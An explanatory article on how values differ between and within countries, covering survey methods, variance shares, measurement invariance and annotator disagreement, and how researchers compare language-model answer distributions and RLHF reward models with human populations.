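# How human values and opinions vary across populations, and how language models measure and model that variation

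## What the two studies asked, and the concepts needed to follow them

People's answers to questions of value and policy differ between and within countries, and survey researchers have long measured these differences. Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, answer the same kinds of question. Some AI researchers now measure whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Others train models to predict what a group thinks, or to write a text that people who disagree could all accept. Two early studies illustrate these approaches. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared one model's answers with national surveys. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to write statements for small groups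 of people who disagreed.

Among other questions, Bakker and colleagues asked participants in the United Kingdom, "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" One participant agreed, writing that slower driving would cut pollution and deaths and would hardly lengthen journeys. Another thought the limits were mostly fine and liked the lower ones around schools and parks. A third wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the 30mph limits in built-up areas and enforce them better.

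Some of this is factual, such as whether slower traffic reduces deaths and by how much. But two people could accept the same figures and still weigh a slower journey against a safer road differently. A subjective question is one on which informed people can disagree without any of them making a factual error. Bakker and colleagues used much the same test to choose their questions, looking for issues on which "reasonable, well-informed people might legitimately disagree".

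Their participants disagreed with one another. Before writing anything, each person rated their agreement with a blunt version of the question ("We should lower the speed limit on roads") from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Only about 5 per cent of ratings across all questions fell on the neutral midpoint. In one test set, at least one member of the four- or five-person group took the opposite side from the rest in about half of the rounds. In a second test set, on different topics, this happened in 37 per cent of rounds.

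What a group thinks about speed limits is therefore described by an answer distribution rather than a single number. The distribution is the share of the group that gives each answer, such as 60 per cent yes and 40 per cent no. It loses some information. The participant who wanted lower limits only in built-up areas would have to be counted as a yes or a no, and that count would hide how close this view is to the one about schools and parks.

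A language model also has an answer distribution. When it is given a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and researchers can read off the probabilities of the answer options. Durmus and colleagues did this for a survey question that asks people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. In the USA, 41.2 per cent of respondents chose "a strong economy", compared with 48.67 per cent in Turkey and 83.08 per cent in Russia. The model gave that option a probability of 1.35 per cent. Each national figure is the share of people who held that opinion, whereas the model's figure is how often one system would pick the option if asked the question repeatedly.

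### How an assistant is made

The way developers make an assistant helps explain why a model might put nearly all its probability on one side of a question that splits whole countries.

They start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised as recently as November 2026, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the large base model Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties, as if continuing a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, replied to the same words with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

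Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers first fine-tune the base model on example questions with good answers, so that it learns to reply instead of merely continuing the text. Then they train it on preferences, the stage where other people's opinions affect it most directly. Lambert also describes a newer stage, in which the model practises on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. This stage helps little with subjective questions, such as those about speed limits, because no program can check the answers. A post-trained model is one that has gone through this further training, on examples and on human or AI judgements. Nearly every chatbot the public uses is a post-trained model.

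The preference stage took its standard form in the work of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who made OpenAI's InstructGPT. Paid contractors looked at between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs, a better answer and a worse one, and trained a reward model on the pairs. A reward model is a model that learns from people's ratings or choices to predict how much they will like or agree with a text. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the score r. The usual formula connecting scores to choices is

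probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability is one half if the scores are equal and about 73 per cent if A's score is higher by 1. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step also includes a penalty for moving too far from the assistant's starting behaviour.

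Since 2022, many developers have started using an AI model's judgements alongside or in place of people's. Lambert reports that nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI judgements went into the latest models. Some methods now skip the separate reward model. The best known of these, direct preference optimisation, is still based on the formula above, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved.

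### Where the raters' differences drop out

The formula includes the prompt and the answer but not the rater. Liu and colleagues say that it "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback", meaning that all raters share the same underlying preferences and any differences between their choices are due to chance.

A reward model can come out the same whether its raters are split into two camps with firm views or are all undecided. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer that supports lowering speed limits to one that opposes it. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The gap is also 0.85 if all 100 raters are torn and each has a 70% chance of picking the first answer.

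The reinforcement step can then make the model favour the majority answer more strongly than the raters did. Liu and colleagues show that, in the exact solution of the standard training objective, the trained model's odds of giving one answer over another are its starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between the answers' reward scores and τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and τ is 1, the trained model gives the majority answer 70 per cent of the time, matching the raters. This rises to 97 per cent when τ is 0.25 and above 99.9 per cent when τ is 0.1. These figures are illustrative, because real training only approximates the exact solution, but they agree with a remark by Durmus and colleagues that models trained on human feedback tend to spread their probability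 less evenly over the options than models trained only to predict text.

Developers had reasons for the assumption. When raters judge whether a summary is faithful to an article, there is a correct answer, and pooling their choices helps to cancel their mistakes. Bakker and colleagues accept the assumption for that kind of task but object to applying it to questions where people hold different values. They complain that earlier methods treat preferences "as if they were homogeneous and static". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) splits the assumption into three parts: that each rater has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that combining the ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Only the third fails when raters disagree because their values differ. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes fitting a reward model to pooled judgements as typical.

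Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and selected them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. Even so, the contractors agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, the team collected only one label for most comparisons, so the data cannot show whether contractors would have split 70/30 on those comparisons. The researchers warned that where raters disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable".

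The assumption seemed to cause few problems within that pool. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the contractors they were trained on. But this tests whether 40 people hired and screened in the same way resemble one another, and provides little evidence of how closely they resemble everyone else.

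### Two different aims

Durmus and colleagues took a finished model of this kind and, without training it further, asked whose opinions its answers resembled. For each of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, they computed how close the model's distribution of answers was to that of each country that had answered the question. They say they were measuring which views a model over- or under-represents, not prescribing what it should say. They also concede that treating a country as one unit is a simplification. A national distribution shows how much people disagree, but not which regions, classes or generations hold which views.

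Bakker and colleagues changed the training to produce consensus statements, which are texts written to win the agreement of a group whose members hold different opinions. Their reward model takes in the question, a candidate statement, and one participant's written opinion, which the standard formula lacks. The same statement about speed limits can therefore get a high score for the participant who likes the present limits and a low one for the participant worried about pollution. They then choose which statement to show the group using a social welfare function, a rule that combines several people's scores into one score for the group.

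The participants supplied the opinions each time, and the model was not trained to hold them. Bakker and colleagues state that they did not train it to adopt or argue for any position. Good results in one study therefore imply nothing about the other. A model could write statements that whole groups accept while its default answers (those it gives when the prompt names no country, group or person) resemble those of a narrow group of people. The reverse is also possible.

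The two studies also need different measures. Bakker and colleagues could ask their participants whether they agreed with a statement, while Durmus and colleagues needed to calculate how far apart two distributions of answers are.

### Three distances

Total variation is the simplest such number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares on each option. If a group splits 60/40 and a model splits 90/10, both differences are 0.30, so the total variation is 0.30. This is also the smallest share of the group that would have to change their answers to match the model's distribution. On the democracy-or-economy question, the total variation between the model and Russia is at least 0.82, because their shares on one option already differ by that much.

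Durmus and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, here 75/25. For each distribution, the calculation multiplies each option's share by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the midpoint's share, then adds the results. This gives 0.078 for the 60/40 group and 0.105 for the 90/10 model. Their average, 0.091, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root, about 0.30, is the distance. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Durmus and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a similarity (0.70 in this example) and average that over all the questions a country answered.

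The two measures happen to agree here, but they differ when nobody in one distribution chooses a particular option. Changing from 50/50 to 60/40 and changing from 90/10 to 100/0 both shift a tenth of the answers, so total variation is 0.10 each time. The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.09 for the first change and 0.23 for the second, which eliminates the minority answer.

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance don't account for the order of a question's options. Suppose a question has four options, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and everyone in a group agrees strongly. One model puts all its probability on the second option, and another puts all of it on the fourth. The first model is closer to the group, but both measures give each model a distance of 1. Wasserstein distance does account for order. It is the minimum total movement needed to turn one distribution into the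 other, where each share of probability moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Dividing by the maximum number of steps, three here, puts the distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so the first model is at 1/3 and the second at 1.

| The two distributions | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 and 90/10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50/50 and 60/40 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
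| 90/10 and 100/0 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Four options: all on the first, all on the second | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Four options: all on the first, all on the fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To use Wasserstein distance, researchers have to assume that the steps between answer options are equally long and decide where "don't know" belongs on the scale, if anywhere. When a question's options include "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation", they have no natural order.

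The choice of measure can change how similar two sets of answers appear. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares several models' answers to a security survey with those of human experts. The models look closer to the experts under Jensen-Shannon divergence than under a chi-square measure, because they match the general shape of the experts' answers but put too much probability on rare options. Chi-square measures usually divide each squared gap by the expected share, so a modest excess on an option that hardly anyone chose counts heavily. A similarity score such as 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

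### The same average, a different amount of disagreement

Many studies report only averages, but a model can match a population's average while misrepresenting how much people disagree. For example, two groups of ten people might rate the speed-limit statement from 1 to 7. In the first group, five people answer 3 and five answer 5. In the second, five answer 1 and five answer 7. Both groups average 4, but the disagreement is mild in the first and strong in the second.

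The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely numbers scatter around their average, is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of a model's simulated answers divided by that of the real group's answers. A ratio of 1 means the spreads match, and a ratio below 1 means the model shows too little disagreement. If a model asked to simulate the second group produced the first group's answers, it would get the average exactly right but have a spread ratio of 0.33.

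*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) computes this ratio for each question in four datasets where language models simulated human respondents. The median ratio was 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three of the datasets and 0.99 in the fourth, a 2016 American election survey, though the paper's main analysis of that survey covers only four questions.

The ratio has to be calculated separately for each question or occasion, and *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) shows why. It compares simulated and real chief financial officers' ratings of their optimism in each of 93 quarters. The quarterly averages were close, at 58.6 for the model and 60.8 for the officers. The standard deviations were also close when all the quarters were pooled, at 16.2 and 17.6. But within a typical quarter, the model's answers had a standard deviation of 12.3, compared with 16.5 for the officers, and the ratio averaged 0.75. The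 pooled figures hid this gap because the model's average changed more from quarter to quarter, which raised its pooled standard deviation without reflecting any disagreement within a quarter.

A ratio of 1 does not guarantee that two groups' answers match, so the ratio should be used alongside a distance measure. Suppose three-quarters of a group answer 4, an eighth answer 2 and an eighth answer 6. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, just as in the group that split between 3 and 5. Yet the two groups have no answer in common, and the total variation distance between them is 1.

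None of these numbers depends on who gave which answer. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling a model's simulated answers among the people they were meant for would leave the average and the spread unchanged, although almost every individual prediction might then be wrong. This hardly matters when comparing a model with a country, but it matters a great deal for the reward model that Bakker and colleagues built, which is meant to predict which member of the group will object.

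## Surveys of people: how much values differ between and within countries

Comparing a model with a country requires data on the country, and most of this comes from a handful of large surveys. Durmus and colleagues took the questions in GlobalOpinionQA from the World Values Survey, which academic teams in each country run with a shared questionnaire, and the Global Attitudes series of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. The European Social Survey covers fewer countries but applies stricter rules to sampling. For the United States, researchers mostly use the General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, and Pew's American Trends Panel.

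| Survey | Coverage | Timing | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | More than 100 countries in all | Seven waves from 1981 to 2022; the eighth is dated 2024–2026 | A new sample of adults each wave, usually 1,000 or more per country |
| Pew Global Attitudes | From about a dozen to over 40 countries a year | Yearly since 2002 | A new sample each year, about 1,000 adults per country |
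| European Social Survey | About 30 countries a round | Every two years since 2002 | A new sample of people aged 15 and over, about 1,500 in most countries |
| General Social Survey | United States | Since 1972, now every two years | A new sample each time, a few thousand adults |
| American Trends Panel | United States | Frequent online surveys since 2014 | The same panel of about 10,000 adults |

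Only the American Trends Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds, while the other surveys show only whether the population as a whole has changed.

The survey teams mostly choose people at random, for example by picking districts, then addresses, then one adult at each address. They then weight the answers, so if young men are 12 per cent of a country's adults but only 8 per cent of its sample, each young man's answer counts one and a half times. With 1,000 respondents, a national figure near 50 per cent is accurate to within about three percentage points, or somewhat less accurate if the respondents live in clusters. Weighting cannot correct for people the interviewers never reach, and the World Values Survey may miss some indigenous populations.

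Surveys that compare countries also need to check their translations. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes how this was done for a survey that the polling company Gallup conducted in 76 countries in 2012. Translators put each question into the local language and back again, repeating the process to keep the meaning comparable. A pilot in 22 countries showed that a question about willingness to punish unfair behaviour confused some respondents because it did not specify who had been treated unfairly, so the team split it into two questions.

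Most of the questions are closed. World Values Survey respondents rate divorce from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), say whether most people can be trusted, and pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home. The limit of five proved hard to apply everywhere, and about 5 per cent of respondents across the survey's history have more than five qualities on record.

### From hundreds of questions to a few dimensions

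Answers to different questions are correlated. In countries where most people say God is very important in their lives, most also tend to reject abortion and want children to learn obedience. Factor analysis uses such correlations to replace many questions with a few dimensions, each a weighted sum of the answers.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced national averages on ten World Values Survey questions to two dimensions. One runs from traditional values (religion, national pride, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance of homosexuality, trust in other people and willingness to sign a petition. Plotting countries on these two axes gives the Inglehart-Welzel map. Sweden is high on both and Jordan is low on both, while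 Russia is fairly secular but close to the survival end.

Two components account for 81 per cent of the variation between national averages on 40 questions that the World Values Survey has asked in every wave. But a country's position on these components doesn't show how many of its citizens disagree with the average.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz based his approach on a theory rather than on existing survey questions. He proposed ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, tend to matter to the same people, and opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The European Social Survey (2023) explains that it adopted his approach because surveys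 usually measured values with separate sets of questions on religion, politics or work, which gave a piecemeal picture.

Respondents to the European Social Survey read 21 short descriptions of people, such as someone who looks for adventure and likes taking risks, and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. Analysts then usually subtract each respondent's average over all 21 answers, so that people who call every description "like me" don't appear to value everything more than others do. The resulting scores show how much a person prioritizes each value relative to the others. Samples from more than 75 countries broadly reproduce the circle, though its shape is less regular in some less developed countries. Countries and individuals can therefore share the same structure but rank the values differently.

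### The share that lies between countries

The usual way to compare disagreement between countries with disagreement inside them is to split the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

total variance = variance of the country averages + average variance within countries

Both terms weight each country by its number of respondents. The between-country share is the variance of the country averages divided by the total.

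In a small example, four people in each of two countries rate the speed-limit statement from 1 to 7. In country A they answer 1, 3, 3 and 5, and in country B 2, 4, 4 and 6. The averages are 3 and 4, and the variance within each country is 2. Each average is half a point from the overall average of 3.5, so the variance of the averages is 0.25. The between-country share of the total variance is 0.25 divided by 2.25, or 11 per cent. There are 16 ways to pair a person from A with a person from B, and the person from B gives the higher rating in 11 of them.

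In real surveys, the between-country share is often about this size. Falk and colleagues measured six economic preferences in 80,000 people, using questions they had first tested against people's choices in experiments with real money. The between-country share ranged from 7.0 per cent for willingness to punish unfair treatment to 13.5 per cent for patience.

For each preference, the highest and lowest national averages are still at least one standard deviation apart, and about four-fifths of country pairs differ significantly at the 1 per cent level. But with 1,000 respondents in each country, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough to reach that level. A statistically significant difference between two countries can therefore be almost useless for predicting what any one person thinks.

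Values show a similar pattern. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets, with values measured differently in each: about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,000 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 85,000 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. Overall, people in different countries agreed on priorities more than they disagreed, "refuting strong claims that culture determines values". Values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships ranked high nearly everywhere. Only conformity seemed to be a value that people might share within a country but not across countries.

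The share depends heavily on the topic. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated it for 243 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries, and averaged the results by topic.

| Topic | Share of variation between countries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | Palikot and colleagues |
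| Religion | 26% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Migration | 17% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Corruption | 17% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Patience | 13.5% | Falk and colleagues |
| Economic values | 13% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Altruism | 12.3% | Falk and colleagues |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | Falk and colleagues |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% | Falk and colleagues |
| Science and technology | 9% | Palikot and colleagues |
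| Trust in other people's intentions | 8.2% | Falk and colleagues |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | Falk and colleagues |

Countries also differ little on which qualities children should learn and hardly at all on the importance of family. Even for sexuality and religion, the topics at the top of the table, most of the variation is between people in the same country.

The exact order of topics is less certain. When Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought the total to 88 countries and gave Western ones more weight, the new results correlated only 0.60 with the old. The between-country share depends on which countries are surveyed, and a more varied set tends to raise it.

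Welzel (2021) argues in *Nationology* that nations matter substantially, because much individual variation is random and averaging removes it, revealing a nation's central tendency. When he averages people's values by town or region, nations account for most of the remaining variation.

Noise makes the between-country share look too small. If 10 units of variance lie between countries and 90 within them, and 30 of the 90 come from misread questions and passing moods, the share without the noise is 10 out of 70, or 14 per cent instead of 10. But averaging over a town also removes real disagreement. If two neighbours have opposite, lifelong convictions about abortion, their answers cancel out just as those of two careless respondents do. Welzel's method suits the study of national cultures, but it discards the disagreement that an answer distribution records.

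Another result from his data is easier to accept, that ethnic, linguistic, religious and demographic groups explain very little variation beyond what nations already explain. These groups do differ on average. In the data of Falk and colleagues, for example, women are less patient and less willing to take risks than men. But most of the disagreement within a country also exists within each of these groups.

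### Values since 1981

Between 1981 and 2022, national averages across 76 countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions that the World Values Survey has asked in every wave. The standard deviation of the national averages rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. Some theorists of modernisation had instead expected values to converge as countries became richer and more connected.

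The share of respondents who chose obedience as an important quality for children fell from 39 to 18 per cent between Australia's first and latest surveys, and rose from 32 to 49 per cent between Pakistan's. More often, countries move in the same direction at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between about 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Income per person roughly doubled in both places over the same period, so income alone does not explain the difference.

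According to Palikot and colleagues, values have diverged globally, while neighbouring countries have become more alike. Much of the divergence comes from rich Western countries moving away from the rest of the world on tolerance and self-expression. Most of the increase happened by the fifth wave, in the mid-2000s, and the differences then levelled off. In 33 countries with data for each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the 2010s did not differ significantly from the 2000s. The eighth wave should show whether the differences have stayed level.

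Disagreement has grown within some countries and shrunk within others. In the United States, election surveys from 1988 to 2024 show rising polarisation on political issues, mainly because opposing camps moved apart between 2008 and 2020.

### Whether the answers are comparable

All these figures assume that a 7 in one country means the same as a 7 in another. Statisticians test this with a model in which each answer depends on an underlying trait:

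answer = starting level + loading × trait + noise

A question's loading is how strongly it reflects the trait. Measurement invariance means that each question's loading and starting level are the same in every country. If only the loadings are equal, researchers can compare how a trait relates to other things, such as income, across countries. To compare national averages, they also need equal starting levels. For example, if a translator's word for "justifiable" is closer to "forgivable", respondents may rate divorce a point higher without being more tolerant. This would change the starting level but not the loading.

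Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the value dimensions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and concluded that the dimensions were not comparable across the full range of countries. The sociologist Maksim Rudnev (2016) recalls in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that he and Hermann Dülmer had tried a similar test earlier, but their models failed to produce a solution because the departures from invariance were so large.

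Welzel argued in reply to critics that researchers should judge a measure by its "external linkages", meaning whether it correlates with what it should, and not by how well its questions fit together. Rudnev (2016) published the response as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*.

He later added a mathematical argument. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, trace much of the failure to the fixed ends of response scales. On a scale from 1 to 10, a country's standard deviation can be as high as 4.5 if its average is 5.5, but only about 2.1 if its average is 1.5, because nobody can answer below 1. Correlations between questions change as answers pile up at one end, so a test can fail even if everyone understands the questions the same way. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, offer a proof of this.

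Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues say in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. One dispute is about what a value index is. Welzel and his co-authors treat it like a cost-of-living index, which a statistician defines by choosing components that need not correlate with each other. The critics treat survey answers as signs of a value that a person really holds, in which case the answers should relate to that value in the same way everywhere.

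The arithmetic argument weakens the step from a failed test to the conclusion that people understood the questions differently, but it does not show that they understood them alike. Correlations with outside measures are useful evidence, but they can be low. Falk and colleagues checked whether World Values Survey questions could substitute for their own measures. For trust, the national averages correlated 0.49 across 60 countries. For patience, the nearest available question was whether children should learn thrift, and the correlation was only 0.09, so ranking countries by the thrift question would give an order almost unrelated to their ranking on patience.

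Comparisons between countries are better supported for acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, which forms a narrower dimension that passes a less strict version of the test. These questions are also among those on which countries have moved apart most, so mistranslation is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The test cannot check a single question, because its model requires several questions for each trait. This affects any study that compares answers one question at a time, as Durmus and colleagues did.

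Response styles are habits of answering that have little to do with the question, such as agreeing with every statement or preferring the ends of a scale. If a habit is more common in one country, it creates a false difference in values. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this and ruled it out as an explanation of their results. Analysts of Schwartz's values subtract each person's average answer from their individual answers, which removes a general tendency to agree but not a preference for extremes.

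Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that will look good to the interviewer, is harder to remove because what looks good varies by country. Respondents who privately accept homosexuality may say they don't in a country where admitting it is risky, while those who privately disapprove may hide their disapproval in a country where it is embarrassing. Both answers make the gap between the countries look wider than it is. Online questionnaires reduce this pressure, which gives the American Trends Panel an advantage over face-to-face surveys.

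The political scientist Philip Converse suggested in 1964 that some people have no opinion until an interviewer asks for one. He compared interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business matched about as well four years apart as two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views and the rest were answering more or less at random.

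Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who do have opinions. Under either explanation, some of the variation in answers within countries is noise, and there is more noise in answers about obscure policy than in answers about religion or abortion. Researchers can reduce it by averaging several questions on the same subject or by asking the same people twice, but most international surveys interview each person only once.

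### One shared culture or several

A large spread of answers could come from one culture whose members vary around a common view, or from two camps with different views. Cultural Consensus Theory, which the anthropologist Kimball Romney and two colleagues set out in 1986, is a way to distinguish these cases. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied it to World Values Survey answers from ten countries on twelve topics.

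The method starts with a table of people's answers and calculates how strongly each pair of people correlate across the questions. Factor analysis, treating people rather than questions as the variables, then gives a series of eigenvalues, each measuring how much of the agreement one pattern accounts for. If everyone shares one culture, a single pattern should account for most of the agreement. A common rule of thumb is that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. Each person also gets a "cultural competence" score for how close they are to the shared pattern. The group's consensus answer is an average that gives more weight to people with high scores.

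For example, if every pair in a group of four people correlates at 0.8, the eigenvalues are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The first is 17 times the second and accounts for 85 per cent of the total, so the four share one culture. If they instead form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and none between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The ratio of the first to the second is then 1, so there are two cultures.

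The ratio can mislead when the camps hold opposite views. If the correlation is 0.8 within each pair and −0.8 between pairs, the eigenvalues are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the same as under full agreement. Only the signs of the competence scores differ, positive for one pair and negative for the other. Pothugunta and Lalor drop these signs when they calculate competence, so in a sharply polarised group their formula would rate both camps as highly competent and place the consensus halfway between them, at a position nobody holds.

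They also sorted their countries by an index of ethnic diversity instead of by the test. The index is the probability that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups, which is 0.01 in Japan and 0.66 in Peru. They labelled Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands "single-culture" and Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States "multi-culture". The index is a poor substitute for the test because, across countries, ethnic and linguistic diversity is uncorrelated with the probability that two random people in a country answer a World Values Survey question differently.

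The study was mainly about language models, and it used the same method to compare people's answers with those of ten models, each of which answered for the ten countries under six prompts. On corruption, the models' consensus matched the human one on at least 80 per cent of questions, but the models' answers agreed with one another more closely than people's did. Part of this extra agreement may come from the design, because one model given six prompts is not equivalent to six independent respondents.

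*Endogenous Partitions* looks for the camps directly, by sorting World Values Survey respondents in 81 countries into groups whose members' answers are as similar as possible. Dividing a society into two or three such groups greatly reduces the disagreement within each, by about ten times as much as dividing it by a trait such as gender. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the groups are formed from the answers themselves. Cutting a single bell-shaped distribution in half at its middle, for example, removes 64 per cent of the variance even though the distribution contains no camps. What the groups disagree about is therefore more informative than the size of the reduction. In the United States, they divide mainly over religious and moral values, which are also where countries differ most.

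## Ratings of AI output: when disagreement is error and when it is opinion

Surveys measure people's views on general topics such as divorce or obedience. Another kind of evidence is people's judgements of particular texts, such as whether a comment is offensive, whether a chatbot's answer is safe, or which of two replies is better. AI developers collect large numbers of these judgements to train models. As in surveys, people disagree partly because they hold different views and partly because of noise.

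Researchers have usually resolved disagreement by using the majority label. They have several people label each text, keep the most common answer, and train a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to reproduce it. This works well when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog.

Majority voting works less well for deciding whether a post is hateful. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two posts that contain the same phrase but go to different raters. Most of the first post's raters find the phrase offensive, and most of the second's do not, so the majority labels contradict each other even if every rater was consistent. Voting can also discard knowledge. In one study the paper cites, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and judged aggression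 differently from graduate students. Such people would be outnumbered on an ordinary crowd-work site.

Davani and colleagues instead trained one model with a separate output for each rater. They tested it on 18 people's hate-speech labels and 82 people's labels for six emotions. In all seven tasks, it predicted the majority's answer at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. The spread of its predictions also better indicated which posts raters would disagree about.

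Keeping every rater's answer also keeps the mistakes. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" because raters may also differ when a text is ambiguous, when they are unsure, or when several answers are correct. A record of which rater gave which answer is not enough to separate these causes.

### Asking the same person twice

A rater who answers the same question differently on two occasions must have departed from their usual view at least once. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on this idea. It defines a rater's primary label as the answer they would give most often if they judged the same text repeatedly without remembering earlier answers. The flip rate, p, is the probability that any one answer differs from the primary label.

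On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person conflict when exactly one of them is a flip. The self-disagreement rate, r, is therefore

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

If raters contradict themselves 18 per cent of the time, the flip rate is 10 per cent. The next step removes the flips from the group's answers:

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p).

Suppose 70 of 100 raters call a comment toxic, and each rater has a 10 per cent chance of flipping their usual answer. The corrected share who usually say "toxic" is (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 75 per cent. On a given day, 67.5 of those 75 raters would say "toxic" and 2.5 of the other 25 would say it by mistake, which gives the observed 70. The corrected 75/25 split counts as opinion. With the same flip rate, a 90/10 split becomes unanimous after correction, because noise alone would produce ten flips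 in 100 answers.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments, using about 100,000 repeated ratings. Few raters had repeated enough judgements to be measured individually, so the researchers pooled comments with similar levels of disagreement. Where raters split about 60/40, they contradicted themselves 29 per cent of the time, which implies a flip rate of 17.6 per cent. Correcting for this changes the split to 65/35, so most of the disagreement remains.

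The same calculation gives a performance ceiling for any classifier that has to choose one answer per item. The table shows how often raters' labels match the most popular answer, before and after the correction.

| Task | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Which meaning of a word a sentence uses | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| What object a picture shows | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| How adult a web page's content is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
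| Whether an article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |

Noise explains hardly any of the disagreement about adult content but much of the disagreement about credibility. The credibility figure is less certain because it comes from 26 people rating 50 articles. Nobody rated the same article twice, so Gordon and colleagues had to infer the flip rate from how predictable each rater's answers were.

The method also assumes that everyone in a pool flips equally often. If ten of 100 raters hold a firm minority view and the pool's flip rate is 10 per cent, the formula removes that view. Gordon and colleagues consider such over-correction unlikely. They checked the method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, and it closed about 27 per cent of the gap in accuracy between single ratings and the raters' usual answers. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of a sincere opinion.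 Raters may repeat an answer because they misread the instructions the same way each time, or change it because they are torn rather than careless.

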